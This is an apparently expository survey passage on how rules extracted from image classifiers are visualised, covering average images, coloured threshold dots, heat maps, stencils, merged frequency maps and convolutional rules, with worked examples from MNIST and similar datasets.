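Averaging preserves the class if it is applied to the numbers that feed the network's last layer instead of to the pixels. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) proves that each class has a convex region in the space of these numbers. The last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum, so if "ship" has the highest score at two points, it also has the highest score at every point between them. The average of the covered images' internal numbers would therefore keep their class, but it would be a list of numbers and not a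 picture.

Running the network on an average image shows whether the network assigns it to the rule's class, and takes no longer than classifying any other image.

### Why untested pixels light up

A rule with eight conditions tests eight pixels, yet the average of the images it covers shows a complete digit. Most of that digit consists of pixels the rule does not test. They appear because pixels in real images vary together, so selecting images by one pixel also indirectly selects them by many others.

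The size of this effect follows from the definition of covariance, which measures how strongly two quantities vary together. Let A be the event that x_i > t, and let 1[A] equal 1 when A happens and 0 otherwise. For any other pixel j,

```
Cov(x_j, 1[A]) = E[x_j · 1[A]] − E[x_j] · P(A)
               = P(A) · E[x_j | A] − P(A) · E[x_j]
```

where E stands for the mean over the training images and E[x_j | A] for the mean over those where A happens. Dividing by P(A) gives

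```
E[x_j | x_i > t] − E[x_j] = Cov(x_j, 1[x_i > t]) / P(x_i > t)
```

The left side is how much pixel j in the rule's average image differs from its average over all training images. It is zero only if pixel j has no covariance with the test on pixel i.

Suppose two neighbouring pixels are either black (0) or white (1). Each is white in 40% of the images, and both are white in 35%. If they were independent, both would be white in only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of images, so the covariance is 0.35 − 0.16 = 0.19. A rule that requires the first pixel to be white raises the mean of the second by 0.19/0.4 = 0.475, from 0.4 to 0.875. On a scale from 0 to 255, the second pixel, which the rule doesn't test, goes from 102 to 223, and the first is 255, so both look white.

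If the rule requires the first pixel to be black instead, the second is white in only 0.05/0.6, or about 8%, of the covered images, so it looks nearly black. The covariance can also be negative. A thin vertical stroke that passes through one pixel usually misses the pixel four columns away, so requiring the first to be white darkens the second.

The derivation also works if A is the event that *all* of a rule's conditions hold, so it applies to whole rules. The covariance is then harder to guess in advance.

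A tested pixel can also be almost black in the average image if, like the border pixel in the earlier example, it needs only a trace of ink to satisfy its condition. Brightness is therefore a poor guide to which pixels the rule tests, so researchers add coloured marks.

### Sensible pictures from almost any rule

A rule's average image can resemble a perfectly normal digit even if the rule itself is strange. Suppose a rule covers a share c of one class and nothing else. Let a be the average of the covered images at some pixel, b the average of the rest of the class, and m the average of the whole class, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Then

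```
m = c·a + (1 − c)·b
a − m = (1 − c)·(a − b)
```

Since a and b both lie between 0 and 1, they differ by at most 1, so a and m differ by at most 1 − c. If a rule covers 90% of the zeros, each pixel of its average image is within 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, of the same pixel in the average zero, whichever pixels the rule tests.

The published rules for digits are much narrower than that. Bologna and Hayashi's widest rule covers about 30% of a class, assuming the 11,272 images divide roughly equally between fives and eights. At c = 0.3, the formula allows a difference of up to 0.7, so the bound is weak for such rules, but a statistical argument leads to a similar conclusion.

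A rule might pick out images of the digit 1 by a speck of dirt in the corner of the scan. If the dirt has nothing to do with how people write, the covered images are in effect a random sample of all 1s. The average of n randomly chosen images typically differs from the class average by σ/√n at a pixel whose standard deviation within the class is σ. With 1,426 images and σ = 0.4, that is about 0.011, or less than three grey levels. The average image would therefore look like a clean, ordinary 1 with at most a dot in the corner, and a reader who judged the rule by that resemblance would approve of it.

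Resemblance to the right digit is weak evidence in any case, because a class average can look like its digit and still lack much of the information that separates it from the other nine. Borji and Lin used the average image of each class as a classifier. They multiplied each test image by each average pixel by pixel, added up the products, and chose the class with the highest total. This was right for 63.1% of the MNIST test digits, while their network reached 99.2%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals, class averages were right only 28.69% of the time, where guessing would give 10%.

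### Averages of three or four images

Very narrow rules have the opposite problem, because the average image depends too much on the few images it includes. Bologna and Fossati extracted rules from a network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. One rule over filter responses, for the class "malignant", covered 190 training images. They needed 67 rules over pixels to describe it, and the 18 whose average images they show cover only three or four training images each.

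They also show the four lesions covered by one of these rules and describe them as very different, although the rule classifies all four correctly. Each lesion has a quarter of the weight at every pixel, so the average is a faint overlay of four shapes, and an edge in it may come from a single lesion. The three lesions covered by another rule look more alike, so their average represents them better. But a reader can't tell from the two average images alone which rule covers the similar lesions.

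In an average image of n samples, a pixel typically differs from the class average by σ/√n due to chance, where σ is the pixel's standard deviation within the class. The last column of the table gives 1/√n, which is this difference as a percentage of σ.

| Rule | Source | Images averaged | Chance deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall with a crack | *Fidex and FidexGlo* | 4,549 | 1.5% |
| Digit one | *Fidex and FidexGlo* | 1,426 | 2.6% |
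| Digit one, after two-step extraction | Bologna and Fossati | 107 | 9.7% |
| Happy face | *Fidex and FidexGlo* | 27 | 19% |
| Malignant lesion | Bologna and Fossati | 4 | 50% |

If a pixel has a standard deviation of 50 grey levels among malignant lesions, its average over four randomly chosen lesions would typically differ from the mean for all malignant lesions by 25 grey levels. The covered images are not really a random sample, since the rule selected them, but any pattern due to the rule has to stand out from this random variation.

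Averaging a large number of images doesn't help if they are not aligned. The average image for the table's crack rule has one small dark area and is fairly bright elsewhere. A second rule, which covers 4,429 images, has an almost identical average image. Cracks run across walls in all directions, so each one darkens different pixels and averaging erases nearly all of them. Digits survive averaging much better because MNIST centres them and people write each digit in roughly the same orientation.

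### Additions that make up for the averaging

One simple addition is a picture of the difference between the rule's average and the average of its whole class, with one colour for brighter pixels and another for darker. For the rule that covers 1,426 ones, this would show whether those ones lean more than the class as a whole. If they lean equally, the picture is close to blank. If they lean more, the upper right and lower left of the stroke are brighter than in the class average, and the upper left and lower right are darker.

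Dividing each pixel's difference from the class average by σ/√n makes rules with different coverage comparable. A single pixel rarely gives a result above 3 or below −3 by chance, but a picture with 784 pixels would have about two such results. The method is unreliable for averages of three or four images. Subtracting the class average also doesn't remove the effect of covariance, so untested neighbours of a tested pixel still stand out.

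A *spread image* shows the standard deviation of each pixel over the covered images. For the four toy images it is:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 93 | 42 | 93 |
| Middle row | 82 | 41 | 84 |
| Bottom row | 105 | 90 | 100 |

The high standard deviations in the bottom row indicate that the grey there is a mixture of black and white. The two pixels the rule tests, top middle and centre, have by far the lowest standard deviations. This is partly unavoidable, because values confined to an interval can have a standard deviation of at most half its length. For example, the condition x₄ ≤ 100 limits the standard deviation of x₄ to 50. Pixels that the rule doesn't test can also have low standard deviations. In MNIST, the corners are black in practically every image, so their standard deviations are almost zero under any rule.

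For narrow rules, it is better to print the covered images themselves, as Bologna and Fossati do with lesion images. Four images fit easily next to the average, and a reader can see that they differ. With 242 or 1,426 images, someone has to choose which to print, and the choice can make a rule look more uniform or more varied than it is. *Fidex and FidexGlo* prints three test images per rule without explaining how they were chosen.

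Another option is to show the *most typical member*, the covered image with the smallest sum of squared pixel differences from the average. For the toy images, the sums are 38,496 for F, 40,650 for A, 82,391 for E and 92,975 for D, so F is the most typical. F also has the smallest total squared distance to the other three images. Unlike the average, F is a real image with sharp edges, and we know which class the network gives it. But F looks like an ordinary ring, so it doesn't show that the rule also covers a bar. Printing the *least* typical member next to it would help, since here that is D, the bar.

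*From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) uses a typical member in a medical system that classifies small patches of images from inside the digestive tract as normal or abnormal. Its rules test how similar a patch is to prototypes, which are points in a network's internal feature space, rather than testing pixels. For example, a condition might require a patch to be highly similar to a certain abnormal prototype. A prototype has no image of its own, so the paper shows the nearest real training patch, which may be some distance from the prototype itself. The method extracted 35 rules from one dataset, each with at most six conditions, and the reader can see real tissue for every prototype in them.

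### Two relatives of the average image

Two other kinds of picture look similar to a rule's average image but have a different meaning.

Shotton, Johnson and Cipolla (2008), in *Semantic Texton Forests for Image Categorization and Segmentation*, trained decision trees to label the parts of a photograph, such as grass or sheep. Each tree sends a patch of 21 × 21 pixels left or right at every branching point until it reaches a leaf. To visualise a leaf, Shotton et al. averaged all the training patches that ended up there. The averaged images show small features such as edges, blobs, ridges and corners.

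A leaf resembles a rule because a patch reaches it only if all the conditions on the path hold. But a patch reaches exactly one leaf in each tree, while a digit can satisfy many unordered rules and so contribute to many averages. A leaf also stores how often each class occurred among its training patches, rather than a single class, and the forest combines these frequencies over several trees.

The proof that an average satisfies its rule does not apply to all leaves either. Shotton and colleagues allow tests on one pixel or on the sum, difference or absolute difference of two. Averaging preserves limits on sums and differences too, but it can violate a limit on the absolute difference. Suppose a leaf requires two pixels to differ by at least 100. A patch with values 200 and 50 qualifies, and so does one with 50 and 200. Their average has 125 at both pixels, so the difference is zero and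 the average patch would go to another leaf.

The other related method is the *classification image*, which comes from research on human vision. An observer sorts many images of random noise, sometimes with a faint signal added, into two classes. The experimenter then averages the noise in each class and subtracts one average from the other. Bright and dark areas in the result show where the noise influenced the observer. Borji and Lin applied the method to neural networks, which can sort far more images than a person can. They used a million noise images to compute one average for each digit, and the averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise.

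These averages describe how a classifier responds to noise and use no training images. In white noise every pixel varies independently, so a pixel that the classifier ignores is uncorrelated with the answer and stays at its usual grey. If we generated noise images with every value from 0 to 255 equally likely and averaged those that satisfy the toy rule, x₁ would come out at 192, x₄ at 50 and the other seven pixels at 127.5, so the picture would show the rule's two tests but not the ring.

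The ring in the rule's average image therefore comes entirely from the training data. Noise has a drawback too, because a network's behaviour on noise may have little to do with its behaviour on real digits. When Borji and Lin's noise averages were used as a classifier in the same way as the class averages, they classified only 25.8% of the MNIST test digits correctly. The noise averages from logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, classified 47.6% correctly, even though they did not look like digits at all.

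Borji and Lin also describe a correction for images whose pixels are correlated, known as whitening. It multiplies the average by the inverse of a matrix that records how all the pixels vary together. In the example with two black-or-white pixels, each has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and their covariance is 0.19. With the overall mean subtracted first, the correction amounts to finding two weights that solve

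```
0.24·w₁ + 0.19·w₂ = 0.24
0.19·w₁ + 0.24·w₂ = 0.19
```

The solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the untested pixel has no weight. With grey levels and several conditions the result is only approximate, because the correction assumes that the answer depends on a weighted sum of the pixels. MNIST also has border pixels that never vary, and the matrix has no inverse unless they are removed. Whitening is useful for a classifier whose workings are hidden, but a pixel rule already lists the pixels it tests, so marking them on the average image is much easier.

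## Marking thresholds on an image

Bologna and Hayashi draw their threshold overlays with coloured dots. A green dot marks a pixel whose value must be above a threshold, a red dot marks one whose value must be at or below a threshold, and a yellow dot marks one with both a lower and an upper limit. For the toy rule about rings (x₁ > 128 and x₄ ≤ 100), the overlay has a green dot in the middle of the top row and a red dot in the centre.

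Their widest rule for telling fives from eights covers 1,705 training images. It has two green dots on the digit's strokes and many red dots around the upper right. An eight closes its upper loop on that side, while a five is usually open below its top bar, so tests for missing ink there would fit a rule for the five. Without the dots, a reader would probably look at the bright strokes, where this rule has only two tests.

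A yellow dot marks a pixel that has to satisfy two conditions instead of one, though next to red and green it is easy to misread as undecided. If the conditions are x > 0.2 and x ≤ 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, the pixel must be medium grey, which in MNIST usually means that a stroke has to end roughly there. Anyone who measures a rule's length by counting dots should count each yellow dot twice.

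### What the background suggests

Bologna and Hayashi use average images as a background and find red dots mostly in the dark areas and green dots mostly in the bright ones. This is partly guaranteed, because an average image always satisfies its own rule. A pixel with the condition "at most 0.11", for example, can't be brighter than 0.11 there. The match between dots and background is therefore weak evidence that a rule is sensible, since a rule that tested specks of dirt would match its own average just as well. Apparent mismatches are more informative, because a red dot on a fairly bright pixel means that the threshold is high, and a green dot on a nearly black pixel means that it is low.

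Another option is to draw the dots on one of the covered images. This would have helped with the handwritten five that satisfied a rule for eight. Bologna and Hayashi print the five without dots, next to the rule's average image, which has them. They suggest that more conditions near the borders of the digit would have excluded the five. With dots on the five, a reader could check each condition against its strokes and look for places where another condition would exclude it. Dots drawn on an image that the rule doesn't cover also show which conditions fail.

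A typical digit satisfies several rules, each with its own dots, so any one overlay shows only one of several adequate descriptions. A reader who sees a single image may mistake its dots for the only reason for its classification.

The dots can also go on a blank grid. The one below covers part of the MNIST frame and shows the earlier eight-condition rule for the digit zero from Nössig, Hell and Moser (2022) in its original form, without grey levels. A plus sign marks a pixel that must have ink and a minus sign marks one that must not.

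```
column   12          18          24
row  7   . . . . . . . + . . . . .
row  8   . . . . . . . . . . . . .
row  9   . . . . . . . . . . . . .
row 10   . . . . . . . . . . . . .
row 11   . . . . . - . . . . . . .
row 12   . . . . . . . . . . . . .
row 13   . . . . . . - . . . + . .
row 14   . . . . . . . . . . . . .
row 15   . . . . . . . . . . . + .
row 16   . . - . . . - . . . . . .
row 17   . . . . . . . . . . . . .
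row 18   . . . . . . . . . . . . .
row 19   . . . . . . . . . . . . .
row 20   . . . . . . . . . . . . .
row 21   . . . . . . . . . . . . .
row 22   . . . . . . . . . . . . .
row 23   . . . . . . . . . . . . .
row 24   . . . . . . . . . . . . .
row 25   . . . . . . . - . . . . .
```

The rule tests no pixels on the left side of the zero, so a closing bracket of the right size would satisfy all eight conditions. This is obvious on the blank grid but hard to notice on the average of the covered images, which shows a complete zero behind the marks. However, the blank grid doesn't show where the digit is, so a reader who didn't know the rule was for a zero could hardly guess that four of the minus signs are in its hole.

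### Strict and loose thresholds look alike

A dot shows the direction of a test but not its threshold. Suppose a rule requires one pixel to be at most 0.11 and another to be at most 0.77. Both get the same red dot, but on the scale from 0 to 255 the limits are grey levels 28 and 196, so the first pixel has to be almost black, while the second can be as light as a light grey.

The difference between the two thresholds matters less for scanned digits than for photographs of faces or skin. Most pixels in scanned digits are close to black or close to white, so both thresholds may divide the images in nearly the same way. For example, if a pixel's brightness is at most 0.11 in 600 of 1,000 digits, between 0.11 and 0.77 in 60, and above 0.77 in 340, then 600 digits meet the strict condition and 660 meet the loose one. These photographs contain far more medium greys. If a pixel's brightness were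 spread evenly from 0 to 1, 11% of the images would meet the strict condition and 77% would meet the loose one.

When the dots lie on a single image, the reader also can't see how close that image comes to failing a condition. The *slack* of a condition is the distance between the pixel's value and the threshold. It is x − t for a condition x > t, and t − x for a condition x ≤ t. Here is an invented rule with four conditions, along with the values of an image that it covers:

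| Pixel | Condition | Dot | Value in the image | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | x > 0.30 | green | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| b | x > 0.85 | green | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| c | x ≤ 0.11 | red | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| d | x ≤ 0.77 | red | 0.75 | 0.02 |

The overlay's two green dots and two red ones don't show how close the image is to the edge of the rule's box. If pixel d brightens by just over 0.02, or about five grey levels, the rule no longer covers the image. Pixel a could darken by more than half the brightness range and the rule would still cover the image. Because the smallest slack is just over 0.02, all four conditions still hold if every pixel changes by less than 0.02. An image that leaves the box may still keep its class, because another rule for the same class may cover it.

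The shade of a dot can restore the missing information by representing either the threshold or the slack. If the colour is deeper the more of the brightness range a condition excludes (30% for a, 85% for b, 89% for c and 23% for d), b and c stand out. If it is deeper where the slack is smaller, b and d stand out. Thresholds are part of the rule, so shading by threshold suits an average image or a blank grid. Slack depends on the image, so shading by slack suits an overlay on a single image.

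Printing the threshold next to each dot is more exact. Eight thresholds fit easily on an enlarged image of a digit. With 20 conditions, some on neighbouring pixels, the thresholds would overlap, so it would be better to number the dots and list the conditions beside the image.

Two grey images without dots can also show the whole rule. The first gives each pixel the lowest value the rule allows, and the second gives it the highest. For the toy rule, the first image is black except for x₁ = 129, and the second is white except for x₄ = 100. The rule covers exactly those images whose pixels all lie between the two. Neither image looks like a ring, so the pair is more useful for checking a rule than for understanding it.

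### Why a heat map cannot replace the dots

Heat maps are a more common way to explain how a classifier treats an image. They give each pixel one number, usually its influence on the answer, and show it as a colour. One number per pixel is not enough here, because a condition has both a direction and a threshold, and a yellow dot stands for two thresholds. The problem is worst for pixels that have to be dark.

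One simple way to make a heat map is to turn each pixel black in turn and record whether the classification changes. For the toy rule and ring A, where x₁ = 220 and x₄ = 10, this method misses the pixel that the rule requires to be dark. When x₁ becomes 0, the rule no longer covers the image, so x₁ gets a high value. When x₄ becomes 0, its condition still holds, so x₄ gets the same value as the seven pixels that the rule doesn't test.

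Methods that multiply each pixel's value by a weight have the same problem in a stronger form, since a completely black pixel gets zero whatever its weight. A third method is to try both black and white for every pixel. Then x₁ and x₄ both get high values, but in the same colour, so the reader can't tell that one has to be bright and the other dark.

A heat map can use positive and negative numbers to show whether making a pixel slightly brighter would raise or lower the score for a class. This comes closest to showing a direction. But for a threshold rule, a slight change has no effect unless the pixel is at its threshold. In ring A, x₄ could brighten by 90 grey levels before the score changed, so the map would be blank there too. Even where the map isn't blank, it shows the effect of a small change to one image, while a red dot marks a limit that applies to every image the rule covers.

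### Stencils for black-and-white pixels

Hidden thresholds are not a problem when every pixel has only two possible values. Nössig and colleagues compare each of their rules to a filter laid over an image. The image satisfies the rule if it has ink at every plus sign and none at any minus sign. The grid above therefore contains the whole rule, and anyone could apply it by hand.

They compared several ways of preparing the digits, including rounding the grey values and averaging over small blocks. They chose black and white at full resolution because it produced the rules they found most expressive and its results were consistently among the best. This choice still involves a threshold, but at an earlier step, where someone has to decide how bright a pixel must be to count as ink. A pixel just above that limit looks the same in the stencil as one in the middle of a thick stroke. They acknowledge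 in a later paper that a small change in the brightness of one pixel can change the whole prediction.

Nössig and colleagues also draw several rules on one image, giving each rule its own marker shape. Shades of red mark pixels that must contain ink, and shades of blue mark pixels that must be blank. They make one picture for each cluster of similar zeros. For straight zeros, the red markers form a narrow oval around a long field of blue ones. For round zeros, the oval is much broader, and the blue markers are spread evenly in a circle inside it. A reader can study a single rule by following its marker shape across the picture. This only works for a handful of rules, since 20 different shapes would be too hard to tell apart.

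In the later paper, Nössig and colleagues illustrate a partial match with the digit that meets six of a rule's eight conditions. Red crosses mark pixels that must contain ink, and blue diamonds mark pixels that must be blank. The marks look the same whether or not the digit meets the condition, so the reader has to find the two failures by comparing each mark with the strokes. Circling the failed marks would make this comparison unnecessary.

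The picture also helps them choose the threshold for accepting a partial match, which they set at 70% of the conditions. They argue that a lower threshold would be unreasonable, because the picture suggests that one could draw almost any digit so that it meets half of the marks. This is a good use of a stencil, since the percentage alone doesn't show how little four of these eight marks constrain a shape.

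The colours in these pictures mean the opposite of those in Bologna and Hayashi's. Red means "ink here" in one and "no more than this much ink" in the other, so a reader who moves between the papers needs to check the legend. Crosses and diamonds also work better than dots for the about one man in twelve who has difficulty telling red from green, since a green-and-red overlay may show him only where the tests are.

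### Highlighted strips from a flattened image

The rules in *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* test patterns of three neighbouring pixels rather than single pixels, but they can still be marked on the image. The model was built for sequences such as heart recordings, so each MNIST image first becomes a single row of 784 values. The model divides this row into regions of three pixels and sorts all stretches of three neighbouring values into five groups of similar patterns. A condition holds when a certain pattern occurs in a certain region. To draw a rule, the paper colours the stretches that match the rule's conditions and folds the row back into a 28 × 28 image.

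The marks are horizontal strips, because pixels that are next to each other in the flattened row are nearly always side by side in the image. A pixel and the one directly below it are 28 places apart, so no single condition can describe a piece of a vertical stroke. Because 28 isn't divisible by three, some regions start at the right-hand edge of one line and continue at the left-hand edge of the next. For example, the highlight for the region with pixels 27, 28 and 29 would appear in two pieces on opposite sides of the picture. This hardly matters in MNIST, where the edges are almost always black, but it could matter in a photograph.

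A highlight also gives less information than a coloured dot, because it shows where a condition applies but not which of the five patterns has to occur there. For the rule that separates ones from zeros, the reader learns from the text that the highlighted areas have to be black.

An image satisfies the rule only if all the coloured areas are black at the same time. The paper suggests reading these areas "like importance attention", as a heat map of the areas that matter most. This is misleading in one respect, because each area in an attention map contributes its own share, so an image that matches most of the areas gets most of the total score. The paper also measures how often each rule is right, which heat maps usually don't show. The rules it prints for MNIST all have a precision above 0.9, meaning that more than 90% of the images that satisfy the rule belong to its class.

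### Many rules in one picture

There are two reasons to combine several rules in one picture. A rule set for digits can easily contain hundreds of rules, and few readers will look at that many overlays. Also, in some classifiers, no single rule decides the class.

A Tsetlin machine classifies a black-and-white image using many rules, called clauses, that vote. Each clause requires some pixels to have ink and others to have none. For every possible condition in a clause, a small automaton learns from rewards and penalties whether to include it. Typically half of the clauses for a class vote for that class and half vote against it, and the machine picks the class with the highest total.

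A single clause is easy to draw on the pixel grid, with white for required ink, black for required blank pixels and grey for everything else. But a clause that matches an image adds only one vote, so its picture shows one piece of evidence, not a sufficient reason. The reader also needs to know which way the clause votes. A clause that votes against "zero" may look like part of a seven, which would mislead a reader who took it for a description of zeros. Nössig and colleagues report that a convolutional version by Granmo and colleagues reaches 99% accuracy on MNIST. Its patterns work like small filters, and Nössig and colleagues find them less self-explanatory than their own rules.

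*Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces the Rule-based Representation Learner, which also adds up the contributions of many rules. The classifier compares every pixel with a list of randomly chosen thresholds, builds logical rules from the results, and gives each rule a weight for each class. Wang and colleagues didn't design it for images, but they tested it on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of clothing in the same format as MNIST. The rules it learned there had 34.5 conditions on average, compared with fewer than 13 on 11 of their 12 other datasets.

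For each type of clothing, Wang and colleagues order the rules by weight and combine the first ten into one *requirement map*. A white pixel in the map means the combined rule requires a value close to white, a black pixel means it requires a value close to black, and a grey pixel means it has no requirement. They say the maps show how the classifier distinguishes T-shirts from pullovers by their sleeves. This is plausible because a long sleeve occupies pixels that are always background in a picture of a T-shirt.

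The description of the maps doesn't cover what happens when one rule requires a pixel to be bright and another requires it to be dark. This is probably common, because ten rules of average length contain about 345 conditions for 784 pixels, and many of those conditions will fall on the same parts of the clothes. If opposite requirements cancel out, grey can mean either that no rule tests the pixel or that several rules test it with conflicting requirements.

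These maps can also fail to show that a rule contains "or". Unlike the other rules in this account, this classifier's rules may require at least one of two conditions to hold. A rule made of ten such either-or pairs, all of which must be satisfied, has only 20 conditions, but there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose one from each pair, and each would need its own ordinary stencil. A requirement map would mark all 20 pixels, as if an image had to satisfy every condition.

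*Frequency maps* show how often a classifier uses each condition. Wang, Wang and Tang (2020) make them in *Interpreting Deep Learning Model Using Rule-based Method* with a method called multi-level decision (MLD). They train a small neural network on black-and-white digits and replace each neuron with a decision tree that imitates it. For any image, they can then trace the final answer back through the trees to collect all the pixel conditions that led to it. The score of a condition such as "pixel 300 is 1" is the number of images whose decision uses it, divided by the total of these counts for all conditions. For each digit, they map the scores of the "is 1" and "is 0" conditions onto the 28 × 28 grid.

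Wang and colleagues find that these maps roughly show the outlines and surroundings of the ten digits. Keeping the two kinds of condition apart is a clear improvement over a heat map, because readers can see which pixels have to be dark. The trees give the same answer as the network on about 89.5% of the test images, so for roughly one image in ten, the conditions added to the counts led to a different answer from the network's.

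A condition can also be counted often without having much influence. Every image that enters a decision tree goes through its first test. Suppose this test checks a pixel that is black in 90% of the images. The condition "is 0" is then counted nine times as often as "is 1", although it excludes only 10% of the images and "is 1" excludes 90%. Since most MNIST pixels are black most of the time, counting tends to favour conditions that carry little information.

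### Two rules that cancel each other out

A merged map also loses the connection between the conditions of each rule. The "slanted" images from the discussion of averages, in which exactly one of two corner pixels, A and B, is bright, make this easy to prove. Two rules describe this class completely:

```
IF A is bright AND B is dark   THEN slanted
IF A is dark   AND B is bright THEN slanted
```

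If the map gives +1 to a pixel that has to be bright and −1 to one that has to be dark, then adds up the rules, both corners come out at zero. The map is grey everywhere, as if the class had no requirements. Separate frequency maps don't solve the problem, as a comparison with the opposite class shows. An image is "not slanted" if both corners are bright or both are dark, which again takes two rules. If each of the four rules has the same weight, the counts are as follows:

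| Class | Rules with A bright | Rules with A dark | Rules with B bright | Rules with B dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Not slanted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two classes have no image in common, yet their maps are identical. Better colours or more careful reading could not tell them apart, because the counts no longer contain the information needed. Wherever two rules disagree, the map could instead follow the rule with the greatest weight. The map for "slanted" would then show A bright and B dark, which is a real rule, but it would not match any image that the other rule covers.

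This can also happen when rules don't contradict each other. Polato and Aiolli (2019), in *Interpretable preference learning*, trained a classifier to recognise whether crosses have won a game of noughts and crosses. Its eight most important rules for a win were exactly the eight possible lines of three. If we merge these eight rules into a frequency map of the board, each square gets the number of lines that pass through it:

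| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Middle row | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Bottom row | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The map correctly suggests that the centre is the most useful square, but it doesn't show that a win takes three crosses in a line. Crosses along the top row total only 8 and win, while crosses in the centre and the two top corners total 10 and don't. The map is therefore wrong about who has won, even though all eight rules behind it are correct and don't conflict.

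Polato and Aiolli avoid this problem for MNIST by drawing the connections between pixels. Their MNIST classifier uses products of two pixel values, which are large only if both pixels are bright. On a scale from 0 to 1, two pixels at 0.9 give 0.81, while one at 0.9 and one at 0.1 give 0.09. They draw each important pair as a line between its two pixels, over the average image of the class. In the picture for telling a zero from a nine, the lines follow the large curve of the zero. A four differs from a six mainly by its horizontal dash.

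Unlike a frequency map, the lines show which pixels are paired. However, only the pixels at the two ends of a line are tested, so a line along the dash of a four doesn't mean that there must be ink in between. A product also can't require a pixel to be dark, because a black pixel makes the product zero. A rule with eight conditions has 28 pairs of pixels, so connecting them all would produce a tangle after two or three rules. The different marker shapes used by Nössig and colleagues work better for rules of that length.

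### When a merged map is still useful

Merged maps are still reliable for questions about single pixels. If a map includes every rule in a rule set and marks every pixel that at least one rule tests, changing the unmarked pixels can't affect which rules cover an image. This doesn't hold for a map of only the ten most important rules, because the eleventh may test any of the unmarked pixels. It also doesn't hold for a map in which opposite requirements cancel out, because a tested pixel can then appear unmarked.

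Such a map quickly shows whether a rule set tests pixels in the wrong place. If the rules for classifying clothing test many pixels in the corners of the frame, where there are no clothes, the classifier may be using an accident of how the pictures were taken. Without the map, noticing this would mean looking through hundreds of separate overlays. Finding out which rules are responsible, and what else they require, still means examining the rules one by one.

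A merged map can also show directions reliably if the rules agree. They are likely to agree on the sleeves of pullovers, where every rule for T-shirts that tests a pixel should require background. To show where rules agree, the map could use brightness for the share of rules that test a pixel and colour for how many of those require it to be bright. For the "slanted" images, it would then show that every rule tests the corner pixels but that the rules are evenly split on whether each should be bright. The reader still couldn't reconstruct the two rules, but would know to look at them separately before interpreting the corners.

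## Rules over patches and filters instead of single pixels

A condition on a pixel tests a fixed position in the image, so it keeps its meaning only while objects stay aligned across images. Suppose a rule requires the pixel in column 12 of a certain row to have a value above 120 and the pixel in column 14 to have a value of at most 30. The table shows that row in an image of a thin vertical stroke and in two copies, each shifted by one pixel.

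| Image | Columns 10 to 15 | Column 12 > 120? | Column 14 ≤ 30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 40, 250, 60, 0, 0 | yes | yes |
| One pixel to the right | 0, 0, 40, 250, 60, 0 | no | no |
| One pixel to the left | 40, 250, 60, 0, 0, 0 | no | yes |

Shifting the image by one pixel in either direction moves it outside the rule's box, although few people would notice the difference. The rule is much less sensitive to other changes. At column 12, the original is 130 grey levels above the minimum the rule requires, so the stroke could lose half its brightness and still satisfy the condition.

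MNIST centres its digits, which removes most shifts of whole digits but doesn't align their parts. Two zeros with the same centre but different widths have their sides in different columns, so a rule that tests pixels on the sides of a narrow zero may exclude a wide one.

Faces are harder to align because people turn and tilt their heads. *Fidex and FidexGlo* shows a rule for happy faces as dots on the average of the 31 training images that the rule covers. The dots fall on the teeth, the right corner of the mouth, the fold of the left cheek, an eyebrow, the forehead and the chin, with one more at the bottom left of the picture. On two of the three test faces shown beside the average, the dots fall on roughly the same features. The third face has a slightly different pose, and the dot for the teeth falls on the lower lip and the dot for the eyebrow on a dark part of the nose.

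The rule still covers this face because its conditions concern only the brightness at certain positions, and the lip and nose happen to have suitable brightness. The claim that the rule detects teeth is therefore an interpretation of the average image, and it is false for some of the faces that satisfy the rule. For another rule in the same paper, one of the test faces also has a different orientation, but the dots still fall on similar features.

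### Small patterns tested at every position

*Rule Extraction From Binary Neural Networks With Convolutional Rules for Model Validation* (Burkhardt, Brugger and colleagues, 2021) proposes *convolutional rules* because single pixels are hard to interpret. These rules describe pixels by their relative positions in a small window. A program tests each rule with the window at every position in the image, as a convolutional network applies its filters. The length of a rule therefore depends on the size of the window, not the size of the image.

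A 2020 preprint by Burkhardt, Brugger and colleagues with the same title gives an example for a window of 3 × 3 black-or-white pixels. With the pixels numbered from 1 to 9, row by row, the rule holds if pixel 6 is white and pixel 8 is black, or if pixel 9 is white. Each alternative gets its own small picture. Here a plus sign stands for a pixel that must be white and a minus sign for one that must be black:

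```
. . .            . . .
. . +     or     . . .
. - .            . . +
```

The paper draws these as white and black squares on grey. Each alternative has its own picture, so the reader can see which conditions belong together.

A 3 × 3 window fits into a 28 × 28 image at 26 × 26 = 676 positions. Ordinary pixel rules would need a separate rule for both alternatives at each position, or 1,352 rules, to express "this pattern occurs somewhere". A convolutional rule also solves the problem with the shifted stroke. The pattern "a bright pixel with a dark pixel two places to its right" occurs in all three rows of the table. But it also occurs along the right-hand edge of almost any thin stroke, so on its own it hardly helps to tell a one from a seven.

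Burkhardt and colleagues extract their rules from a binary neural network, whose neurons can output only two values. They first convert each grey image into black and white dots whose density imitates the shades of grey. For each filter in the network, they then collect windows from the training images and the filter's output for each window, and search for a formula that gives the same outputs. The search starts with a random formula and corrects it one misclassified window at a time. The algorithm removes conditions if the formula wrongly rejects a window and adds a condition if it wrongly accepts one. The user fixes the number of alternatives in the formula in advance.

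The outputs of these formulas at all positions form new black-and-white images, which are used to learn the next layer's formulas. A pooling layer, which keeps the largest value in each small group of neighbours, needs no learning because it is an "or".

Burkhardt and colleagues compared this layer-by-layer method with learning rules directly from the images and the network's answers. The layer-by-layer rules agreed with the network more often on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and especially CIFAR-10. They were not much better at predicting the true labels, with only a slight advantage on CIFAR-10, and the network was more accurate than all the rules.

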